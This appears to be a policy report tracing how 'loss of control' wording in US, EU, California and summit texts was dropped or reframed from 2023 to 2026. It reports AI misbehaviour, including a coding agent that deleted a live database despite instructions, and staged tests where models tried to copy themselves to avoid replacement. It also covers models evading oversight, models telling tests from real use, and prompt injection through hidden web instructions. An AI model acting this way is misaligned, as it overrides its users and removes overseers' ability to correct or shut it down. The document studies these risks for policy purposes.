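# Loss of control in AI policy since 2025: where the wording was dropped, recast or kept

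## What loss of control means in policy texts, and where the phrase stood at the end of 2024

In AI policy, loss of control is the risk that people will lose the ability to direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Governments began to write the idea into official documents in the autumn of 2023, when the United States issued an executive order on AI and 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. By the end of 2024, ministers had returned to it at a second summit in Seoul, the EU had put it in the preamble to its AI Act, and California's legislature had passed a bill with a shutdown requirement, which the governor vetoed. After January 2025, much of the wording disappeared from US federal policy and summit declarations or was replaced by the language of security. Over the same period, California, other US states and the EU wrote the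 risk into their rules, in the EU's case through its code for makers of the most capable models. Whether this is a retreat depends on what the phrase covers and what counts as a change.

### Misuse, malfunction and loss of control

More than 100 independent experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), an assessment that governments initiated at the Bletchley summit. The report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, meaning the effects of very wide use, such as lost jobs. (EU law uses "systemic risk" differently, for the large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause.) The report places loss of control under malfunctions, alongside the far more familiar faults it calls reliability challenges.

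A fraudster who has a chatbot write messages that seem to come from the victim's bank is misusing it. The system does what its user wants, and the user causes the harm. A chatbot that gives a traveller an invented train time is malfunctioning in the ordinary way. Nobody wanted the error, and anyone who notices it can correct the answer or close the window. With loss of control, these remedies start to fail. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, cite a coding system that wiped a product's entire live database despite explicit instructions to change nothing.

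Stix and colleagues use the wiped database to show that whether an incident counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The EU's Code of Practice describes the risk as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and the user of the coding system could not reliably direct it. The *International AI Safety Report* sets a higher bar, requiring that systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The user regained control easily, so the case does not meet that definition. Loss of control therefore already happens under the Code's wording, whereas the *International AI Safety Report*, drawing on evidence published before December 2025, concluded that the systems of that time were not yet capable of it.

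The widest definition comes from a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. One of the definition's alternatives is a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". Read literally, that includes many ordinary software failures.

Stix and colleagues propose handling the range of meanings by dividing loss of control into three degrees. "Deviation" covers harm that people can contain fairly easily, "Bounded" loss of control covers great damage that they can contain only with difficulty and at high cost, and "Strict" loss of control means a permanent catastrophe such as human extinction. The line between Deviation and Bounded is about $1.4 billion of economic loss, a figure taken from a 2011 US Department of Homeland Security assessment and adjusted for inflation. To build the scale, they reviewed 130 works, found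 40 scenarios that met at least one current definition, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic loss.

The scale is more useful as vocabulary than as measurement. It has two axes, severity and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), but the team used the same economic estimate for both, so each scenario has only one number. But its terms distinguish the wiped database, a Deviation, from the Strict loss of control that politicians usually have in mind when they dismiss the idea as science fiction.

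Official wording also tends to cover only one kind of loss of control. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, distinguishes "active" loss of control, in which a system undermines the people in charge of it, from "passive" loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) repeats this distinction. Governments have written mostly about the active kind, using verbs such as "evade" and "subvert". Most of these texts would not cover a ministry that hands its decisions to software and, after some years, no longer has anyone who could take them back.

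### Why the risk fits under both safety and security

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) follows an old engineering usage in defining safety as protection from unintentional harm and security as protection from intentional harm by an adversary. Governments tend to divide their work the same way, with regulators and standards bodies handling accidents, and the police, intelligence services and military handling attacks.

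The line between safety and security is less clear for AI. As *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) points out, a deliberate attack can produce the behaviour that safety work tries to prevent, and measures that reduce accidents may do little against an attacker. For example, an attacker could hide instructions in a web page. If an AI agent (a system that can take actions by itself, such as sending files) reads the page and obeys them, its owner no longer directs it.

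Loss of control belongs under safety because it can happen without an attacker. A model's training can give it an aim that nobody intended, which it then pursues. But such a system can behave much like an intruder. It may conceal what it is doing, gain access that nobody granted or copy itself elsewhere. Security staff already know the defences, such as narrow permissions, monitoring and isolation. The possible damage is also large enough to concern a defence ministry.

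The people most worried about the risk often choose the language of security themselves. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues work at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, and Kelly is a former FBI agent who served on the staff of the National Security Council. They argue that even a five percent chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. Their method, Indications and Warning, comes from the intelligence services, which use it to track threats before they mature. They list seven signs, including deception, self-preserving behaviour and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and rate the situation on a scale from 0 (no signs anywhere) to 5 (control mechanisms fundamentally compromised).

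Reframing a risk means keeping some or all of the work on it while describing it in other words. This can leave loss of control clearly visible in a policy or push it out. If an office understands security as defence against criminals, terrorists and foreign states, a model that goes wrong without any of them has no obvious place on its list. The sign that a security document still covers loss of control is an entry for the system's own conduct, alongside the entries for what people might do with it.

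### The wording at the end of 2024

Several texts show where the phrase stood at the end of 2024. President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set federal policy on AI. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is the statement from the Bletchley meeting. Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) on 22 May 2024. A smaller group of leaders issued a separate document, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

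In the EU, the passage on control is in the AI Act's recital on systemic risk, published on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page. Recitals are the numbered explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. The unofficial guide *Recitals* explains that they impose no obligations, but courts use them to interpret the articles that do. The last of the five texts is the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, according to Wikipedia's entry on the act.

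| Text | Operative words on control | Standing on 31 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" | In force, as part of a definition |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Political commitment by 29 countries (New Zealand joined in October 2024) and the EU |
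| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" | Political commitment by 27 countries and the EU |
| EU AI Act, recital 110, 2024 | The Bletchley words, plus "risks from models of making copies of themselves" | In force, as a guide to interpretation |
| California SB 1047, August 2024 | "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; "promptly enact a full shutdown" | Vetoed, never law |

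These operative passages refer to evasion, oversight and "issues of control", but none contains the phrase "loss of control". The phrase entered legislation and the EU's code only in 2025. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53, the California law that followed the vetoed bill, includes "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" in its definition of a critical safety incident. Searching official documents for the idea gives a more mixed picture of whether concern has risen than searching for the exact words, which appear in few documents before 2025 and more afterwards.

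Each text also lists control as a separate item alongside misuse. The US order gave three examples of what makes a powerful model dangerous: help for non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with offensive cyber operations, and evasion of human control. The ministers at Seoul put weapons in one paragraph and evasion of oversight in the next. The Bletchley countries named "intentional misuse" and control in a single sentence, which the EU then borrowed. A later government can easily drop the item on control, keep those on weapons and cyberattacks, and still have a document that reads as a serious statement about dangerous AI.

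Of the texts, SB 1047 required by far the most on control. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and every derivative that the developer controlled, but not copies held by others. The harms the bill sought to prevent included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by a model acting with little human supervision, where the same conduct by a person would have been a serious crime. Developers would also have had to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if that demonstrably raised the risk of such harm.

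No other text in the table required anyone to be able to switch a model off. The summit statements were not legally binding. The control clause in the US order was part of its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", a large general model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The clause mattered because other parts of the order, such as its instructions on testing, used that definition. Any retreat would therefore start from weak legal requirements.

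### Four questions about a change of wording

When a government replaces one of these texts or renames the body that worked under it, four things may have changed, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Did the name change? Titles, headings and press releases settle this.
2. Did the written mandate change? Here the evidence is the document that assigns the tasks, with the old version beside the new one.
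3. Did the work change? That calls for published tests, staffing, budgets and research agendas.
4. Did anyone's legal duty change? The test is whether a company or an agency must now do something, or may now leave something undone, that the law treated differently before.

An office can drop "safety" from its title and keep the same terms of reference, including the paragraph on systems that evade oversight. A new mandate does not always change the work either, at least at first, since staff partway through a study of deceptive models may finish it under a new heading. Sometimes an office keeps its name and its official tasks but loses the people who did them.

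Legal duties depend least on the wording. If the next summit leaves out the Bletchley sentence on control, companies' obligations will not change, because the sentence never imposed any. The revocation of Executive Order 14110, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* dates to 20 January 2025, is harder to judge, because a presidential order does direct federal agencies. A state can also require incident reporting under a law whose title contains neither "safety" nor "control".

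Commentary on AI policy often covers only the name, which is the easiest of the four to check and has the fewest consequences. A name can affect who applies for jobs at an institute and which minister feels responsible for it, and a new name may be an early sign of other changes. But a name change is weak evidence that a government has stopped working on loss of control.

### The case that attention rose

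Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix and colleagues, November 2025) describes loss of control as a topic of "increased attention for policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic". Its summary makes the stronger claim that the subject "has rapidly become a focal point for legislators, regulators, and industry leaders". The report's evidence is California's SB 53, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the EU's Code of Practice and the safety policies of some leading AI companies. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues made a similar observation three months later, but members of their working group thought that policymakers lacked a general awareness of what loss of control is. Two simulated crises that the institute ran supported their view.

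The examples are real, and they show that not every government stopped talking about the risk in 2025. But they are a selection, consisting of one state law, one federal bill that had not passed and one voluntary code. The list omits the White House, the summits and the government institutes that test AI models, which are where one would look for a retreat. Attention could easily have grown among legislators while it shrank among the officials who work for presidents and prime ministers. Apollo Research also has an interest in the subject, since testing for this kind of behaviour is its business, but the documents it cites are public and contain what it reports.

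By July 2026, scientific texts had moved further in the same direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats loss of control as a separate policy area from cyber misuse and from biological and chemical security. It describes behaviour that undermines control as a major practical obstacle to safety testing. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of government institutes, but they took part as individuals and the document is a research agenda, so it is poor evidence of what any government has decided.

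Most of the 130 works that Stix and colleagues reviewed in the Apollo study do not contain the phrase "loss of control", even where they describe the concept, and the team suspects that the term is simply new. If so, some of the rise in its use in 2025 would have happened even if officials were no more worried than before, because those who would have written "evade human oversight" in 2024 had a shorter label a year later.

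## The revocation of the US executive order on AI in January 2025

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 along with dozens of other Biden-era measures. The revoking order, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), opens with complaints about diversity programmes and border policy. A later order, the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, puts the number of Biden orders and memoranda rescinded by the first at 78. The clause on evading human control was a few words in one of those 78 documents, and it could disappear without anyone in the new administration objecting to it or even noticing it.

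### What the order had required of developers

The clause was part of the definition of a dual-use foundation model, so it had practical force mainly through section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). In that section, Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of such models to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for the national defence.

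The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, was to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, developers had to report any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". Of these, self-replication is the closest to loss of control, because a model that could copy itself to other machines would be much harder to shut down.

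The reporting duty in section 4.2 was narrow. In practice, it depended on computing power, with an interim threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A smaller model fell outside it even if it was good at deceiving its overseers. On self-replication, companies had to report only the results of tests they had chosen to run, so a developer that never tested for it had nothing to report. Section 4.2 also did not stop anyone from training or releasing a model.

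By January 2025 the reporting duty had produced one round of compulsory reports and a draft rule. On 26 January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs such industry surveys, sent a mandatory questionnaire to companies it had identified as building or planning these models. Three days later the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) presented this as a new obligation on developers to share vital information, "especially AI safety test results".

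In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly (Federal Register, 2024). A company that expected to train a model above the threshold in the next six months would have notified BIS by email and then had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. After that notification, it would have had to report to BIS for seven more quarters, even if it had nothing new to declare. The draft repeated the old definition in full, including the words on evading human control.

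BIS justified all this as preparation of the defence industry, arguing that the government needed to know whether the models were reliable enough to build into military equipment, how well companies protected them from cyberattack, and whether adversaries could turn them into weapons. Experts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had likewise described the three dangers in the definition as potential national security risks (CNAS, 2023). Security language was therefore already in use under Biden, when evading human control was listed as a security concern alongside weapons and hacking.

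It is hard for outsiders to judge how useful the reports were. BIS treats survey answers as business secrets, so the public cannot tell whether any developer reported a model that copied itself or misled its testers.

### What stopped and what carried on

The reporting duty and the draft rule both halted on 20 January, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Agencies had already carried out most of the rest of the order. In October 2024 the White House (2024) announced that they had completed every action due in the first year, more than one hundred in all, and the revocation did not undo reports already written. *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, concluded that the repeal by itself "had little substantive impact" for this reason.

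Some continuing measures also survived at first. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, listed two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on how federal agencies use and buy AI, although it expected the new administration to revisit them. It also noted that Trump had left in place two orders Biden issued in January 2025, one on data centres and one on cybersecurity. *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*, by lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth in the National Law Review, found it unclear what would happen to regulations that rested only partly on the old order.

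For loss of control, the most important document to remain in force after the revocation was a national security memorandum that Biden had issued in October 2024 because the order required one. The White House warned in the memorandum that harmful outcomes "could occur even without malicious intent" if AI systems lacked sufficient protections. The memorandum also told the US AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST, what to test for on at least two models. As quoted in Wccftech's *Biden Admin Releases Sweeping Set Of Actions To Protect AI Misuse*, this included whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior". The testing was voluntary for the companies, and the new administration was due to review the memorandum.

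### Executive Order 14179

Trump signed the replacement, Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", on 23 January. It takes up little more than a page in the Federal Register (2025). The old order set out eight principles, the first of which was that AI must be safe and secure. The new order states its policy in one sentence, which is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.

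The old order defined 33 terms. The new one defines only "artificial intelligence", using the same statutory definition as the old order. It therefore has no equivalent of the "dual-use foundation model" category or the list of dangers in that category's definition. The words "risk", "test", "oversight" and "control" do not appear in the new order, and "safe" appears once, in the title of the order Trump revoked.

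Most of the new order's practical effect came from its review clause. Three White House advisers (for science and technology, for AI and crypto, and for national security) were to review all agency actions taken under the old order and identify any that "are or may be inconsistent with, or present obstacles to" the policy of dominance. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed. OMB had 60 days to rewrite its two memoranda. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them told agencies to stop using AI tools unless they could show the tools were not harming the public. The advisers had 180 days to produce an action plan.

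Axios (2025) described the clause as an instruction to "review and freeze" the earlier policies. That is too strong, because agencies had to suspend only what the advisers identified as an obstacle. A testing programme could survive the review if someone in the White House thought that it helped American companies or the armed forces. The new order does not mention the AI Safety Institute at all, as the Council on Foreign Relations analysis noted. One outcome the analysis considered possible was that the administration would keep measures that supported American leadership and cut the regulatory and reporting requirements. For loss of control, this is close to what happened. (Trump also built on the order in December 2025, when he issued one on state AI laws, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).)

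### What the AI Action Plan kept

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July under the names of Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, the advisers for science, for AI and crypto, and for national security. Most of the plan is about deregulation, data centres, power supply and exports. In the introduction, the government also commits to prevent misuse and theft by malicious actors and to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". Unforeseen risks could include loss of control, but the phrase is broad enough to cover almost any risk.

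The section on evaluating frontier models, archived in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), is more specific. It lists cyberattacks, the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and "novel security vulnerabilities". The plan keeps weapons and cyberattacks from the 2023 definition and adds explosives. Where the definition listed evasion of human control, the plan lists vulnerabilities, a word that in security work normally means weaknesses an attacker can exploit.

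That section mentions the conduct of AI systems themselves once, in connection with foreign AI. The government's testers are to look for "backdoors and other malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems used in the American economy. A backdoor is a hidden way in that somebody built deliberately, so the concern is mostly about what China might have put into its products. For American models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, the US institute's name since June) has a general instruction to evaluate national security risks "in partnership with" the developers. Because the plan introduces its risks with "such as", CAISI could test whether an American model evades oversight and stay within its instructions, but nobody has told it to run such tests.

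The subject also appears in another part of the plan, under the heading "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". Interpretability is the study of how a model works internally. The plan acknowledges that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, which makes a particular system's behaviour hard to predict. It proposes a technology programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, working with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. It also calls for all three topics to be priorities in the next national plan for AI research, and for a hackathon at which academics would test systems for "use control", among other things.

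The plan supports research that loss of control makes necessary, but for a different reason. It presents unpredictability as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake. A general who cannot predict how a system will behave will not deploy it, and the research is meant to solve that problem. The plan also does not define "AI control systems". Among safety researchers, AI control usually means safeguards designed to hold even if a model is working against its overseers. A DARPA manager could equally read the phrase that way or as ordinary engineering to keep a drone on course.

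Outside readers disagreed about how much weight to give the section. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours more AI oversight, treated it as central to the plan. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, listed interpretability and model behaviour first among the "high-stakes gaps" it found, in AEI's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). That complaint is wrong about the research agenda, since the plan has a section on the topic. It is fairer about obligations, because nothing in that section requires developers to understand their models or show that people can stop them.

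The plan also has a section on responding to AI incidents, meant to limit the damage to critical services "if systems fail". In principle, this includes malfunctions not caused by an attacker.

Loss of control therefore remained in federal policy on research and incident response, but disappeared from the list of dangers that the government says it will test for and from what developers must disclose. The old approach returned in part in June 2026, when, according to the Congressional Research Service, Executive Order 14409 gave agencies some tasks similar to those in the revoked order, though the oversight of models it provides for is voluntary.

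### The reasons for the revocation and the reply

The administration's main complaint was the burden on companies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), a fact sheet published with the new order, called the Biden requirements "unnecessarily burdensome" and a threat to American technological leadership. The fact sheet uses the word "control" twice, both times to refer to the government's control over AI development.

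The reporting duty imposed a small burden. BIS put it at 5,000 hours a year across all the companies covered, or about two and a half full-time workers. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds, all rich technology firms. BIS had an interest in a low figure, but even several times as many hours would hardly have slowed a company that could afford a training run of 10^26 operations.

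A better argument for revocation is that the order was leading towards stricter rules. The Action Plan says it "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", a complaint about rules that did not yet exist. Once the government has a definition of dangerous models, a threshold and a stream of reports, it is much easier to add a licence or a ban. That is a reason to revoke the order only if one thinks such rules would be a mistake, and many of the order's supporters would have welcomed them.

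Other objections were narrower. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to using computing power as the trigger for reports in Omaar (2024), *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, questioned whether a Cold War law on defence production could support rules on testing AI models at all. BIS's own account gives this second objection some support, because the agency had to explain the safety tests it wanted to collect as information about the defence industry's ability to supply the military.

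The administration's other arguments were competition and bias. The Action Plan describes a race for global dominance in AI, and supporters of the revocation made the same case at the time. The Washington Times (2025), in an article that also noted new gains by a Chinese firm, reported that Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, had told his followers that most of AI's problems required "an ability to innovate faster". But the fact sheet names no model that the old order had delayed, and in September 2024 BIS thought that all or virtually all models in use were below its threshold. The competition argument, like the burden argument, is mostly about future rules.

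The charge of ideological bias applied more clearly to Biden's order, which included a principle on equity and civil rights. The new administration wanted AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The dispute over bias has no bearing on weapons, hacking or models that deceive their overseers, but it helps to explain why Trump revoked the whole order when he could have amended it.

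Critics worried less about the clause than about the signal to industry. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told the IAPP that he expected companies to feel free to pause safety measures and perhaps to resist working with safety institutes abroad. He called the result "a live experiment" in whether firms would keep to voluntary principles. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution was less worried. He thought that much of Biden's order resembled Trump's first-term orders on trustworthy AI, and that the new administration would not want advanced models in hostile hands. Kerry's point holds up well for misuse, which the Action Plan takes seriously, but it gives no reassurance about loss of control, which can happen without a hostile actor.

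### How much protection was lost

The revocation removed very little protection, if protection means a rule that kept a dangerous model from being built or released, because the order contained no such rule. A developer whose model could evade human control was as free to release it before the revocation on 20 January as after it.

The government did lose a source of information, and the loss grew with time. BIS expected more companies to cross the threshold over the following years, although Commerce could have raised the threshold. Under the draft rule, officials would have known about large training runs up to six months ahead and could have asked each developer what its tests had found. Without the rule, they depended on what companies chose to share. This matters more for loss of control than for the other dangers on the list, because police or intelligence services may pick up signs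 that someone is using AI to make a weapon, while the first signs that a model deceives its testers will usually appear inside the company that trained it.

The revocation also left officials without a federal definition that included models that evade oversight. To write a rule about such models, they would have had to argue for a definition from the start.

The Commerce Department kept the power to run the survey after the revocation, because BIS had drawn its authority from the Defense Production Act through Executive Order 13603, an older order that delegates the president's powers under the act to the department. A later Secretary of Commerce could send the same companies the same questionnaire, including the question about self-replication, without a new law.

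## The Paris summit of February 2025 and the New Delhi summit of 2026

On 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump revoked the US order, France hosted the AI Action Summit, the third meeting in the series that began with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley. The summit's closing statement does not mention people losing control of AI systems.

### What the Paris statement covers

The AI Action Summit (2025) statement has six priorities: wider access to AI; AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"; innovation without market concentration; the future of work; sustainability; and international cooperation. The signatories announced a platform for public interest AI, welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, and backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

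The statement uses the word "risks" once, in a promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", which roughly means disinformation. It uses "safe" and "safety" several times without explaining what could go wrong. The words "control", "oversight", "misuse" and "frontier" do not appear. Compared with the two earlier texts, the statement leaves out more than the wording about control.

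| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | "issues of control" | Models that could "evade human oversight" | Not mentioned |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | Help with chemical or biological weapons | Not mentioned |
| False information | Frontier systems may amplify disinformation | Not mentioned | "information integrity" |
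| Work | Employment among the areas where AI carries risks | Retraining for workers | A priority, with observatories on jobs |
| Environment | AI as a help with climate and biodiversity | Developers' use of energy and resources | A priority, with an observatory on energy |

The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept weapons and cyberattacks but dropped loss of control. The Paris signatories had dropped all three. They wrote about other subjects and did not describe the dangers of the most capable models in terms of security or anything else, so they did not reframe those dangers.

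The Paris statement credits the Bletchley and Seoul summits with advancing cooperation on AI safety and notes "the voluntary commitments launched there". In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*, ministers had planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. But the Paris statement contains no thresholds and does not mention the proposals.

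Companies had also promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris. The summit programme included no follow-up with them, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence and security think tank. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington noted in *France's AI Action Summit* that many of the companies had kept the promise. But none of them presented its framework at the summit, and they used the stage to talk about innovation and show new products.

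For loss of control, the lack of agreed thresholds matters more than the missing sentence, which would not have been binding. The Seoul ministers had listed evasion of oversight among the severe risks, so an agreed threshold could have given governments a specific point at which to object to a model that was good at evading oversight.

### The report published just before the summit

The omissions are odd because the summit had scientific advice on this subject. The Seoul ministers had looked forward to the final version of the assessment that governments started at Bletchley "ahead of the AI Action Summit in France". Bengio and the other contributors published it at the end of January 2025 as the first *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio presented it at a Paris university on the Thursday before the summit. According to an AFP report in The Sun Malaysia, he spoke of fake content, biological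 attacks, cyberattacks and, in the longer term, a possible "loss of control".

The contributors gave loss of control a separate section. They concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities it would require, but noted that experts disagreed widely about the following years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm would be so great. Bengio was personally more pessimistic. According to The News International, he told AFP that AI systems might be driven by "their own will to survive".

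Knott pointed out in *Paris AI Summit summary* that the Paris signatories did not mention the report. According to *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, a critical commentary in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, the organisers had pushed the report into a back room as a side event while company executives took the main stage.

The organisers' reason, as Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, gave it beforehand, was that there was no evidence at that time of AI systems escaping human control, and that France wanted to work from whatever scientific consensus existed. The report largely supports her on the systems of early 2025. Apollo Research had published tests two months earlier in which some models tried to copy themselves to another server after learning that their developers meant to replace them, but the testers had staged the situation and no model escaped.

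The report gives much less support for dropping the subject. Its contributors were split over whether loss of control was "implausible" or "likely" in the next few years, which is a reason to keep watching the risk. Bouverot's argument would have justified a short paragraph on loss of control with a caveat about the evidence, but it does not explain why there was none.

The second edition appeared in early February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit. It reached the same verdict on existing systems, but also reported that models had become better at telling tests from real use. This weakens the verdict, which rests partly on how models behave in tests.

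### Who signed and who refused

The published list has 60 signatories, made up of 58 countries (including China and India), the EU and the African Union Commission. CSIS counted 61. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, although both had endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts.

The British government said it agreed with much of the statement, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, but objected that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security". In July a minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), repeated these reasons almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, and pointed out that Britain had signed the summit's separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. A spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer told Reuters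 (Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill) that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest". Downing Street denied that it was following Washington.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. The official reasons make more sense as a complaint that the statement was too weak on dangers to national security. Neither the spokespeople nor Twycross mentioned control, which Britain had raised with other governments at Bletchley 15 months earlier. Three days after the summit, the government again emphasised security when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

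The United States gave no immediate reason for its refusal, Pineau and colleagues reported. According to CSIS, it reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. If so, the two governments had nearly opposite objections, since Britain wanted more on security and the United States wanted less on these other subjects. Neither government publicly complained that the statement left out loss of control.

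### Vance's speech

The closest the United States came to an explanation was Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. He said he had not come to talk about AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple ...", but about AI opportunity. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), his four main points were that American AI would remain the world standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI must be free of ideological bias, and that its growth should benefit workers. He added that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

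Vance's only argument about safety rules as such was about who asks for them. When a massive established company requests safety regulation, he said, governments should ask whether the rule would serve the public or the company. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large firm can absorb the cost of a rule that would put a small one out of business. But a company's motives don't determine whether a model might evade its overseers. The suspicion also hardly applies to Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who were pressing the case that week, because both are academics.

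Vance acknowledged some dangers. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse and to block authoritarian governments' use of AI against other nations, and he said that safety concerns would not all "go out the window". He compared AI to the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, saying that such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands and tools for liberty in the right ones. The comparison fits misuse, where the danger depends on who holds the weapon, but not loss of control, because a sword cannot act on its own.

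Macron answered Vance's attack on regulation by saying "We need these rules for AI to move forward". The Europeans were still closer to Vance in emphasis than this exchange suggests. Macron announced commitments of more than €109 billion for AI in France, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, presented a European total of €200 billion, including €50 billion from the Commission. CSIS observed that Macron described the European model of AI in terms of intellectual property, creativity and child protection, whereas the EU had once spoken of fundamental rights and safety.

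### The objections, and one defence

The final statement was identical to a leaked draft that Transformer had published in the week before the summit. Russell called its failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, urged countries not to sign. According to Knott, its head, Max Tegmark, complained that the statement ignored "the scientific and political consensus" on the risks of smarter-than-human systems. Tegmark was right about the political consensus, since twenty-eight countries had agreed at Bletchley to name control as an issue. The scientific consensus was weaker than he implied, because the report published days earlier had recorded much disagreement about how likely loss of control was.

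Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, called the summit a "missed opportunity". His objection overlapped only partly with Russell's. *Statement from Dario Amodei on the Paris AI Action Summit* named three neglected topics, which were the need for democracies to keep the lead in AI, the risks of AI, and the coming economic upheaval. Vance would have agreed with the first. Amodei also had a commercial interest in the subject, as Vance's remark about incumbents suggests, but his main reason was that he expected human-level AI by 2027, and almost certainly no later than 2030, which would leave governments little time to address the risks.

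A commentary in Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, welcomed the change. It argued that speculative risks had always been a distraction from real and urgent ones, and that by not signing, Britain had missed a chance to confirm their lower priority. This would be a stronger defence of the Paris statement if the signatories had made firm commitments on present harms instead. They recognised the need to protect consumers, human rights and gender equality, but set no rules or deadlines for doing so.

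### Did a wider agenda bring in more countries?

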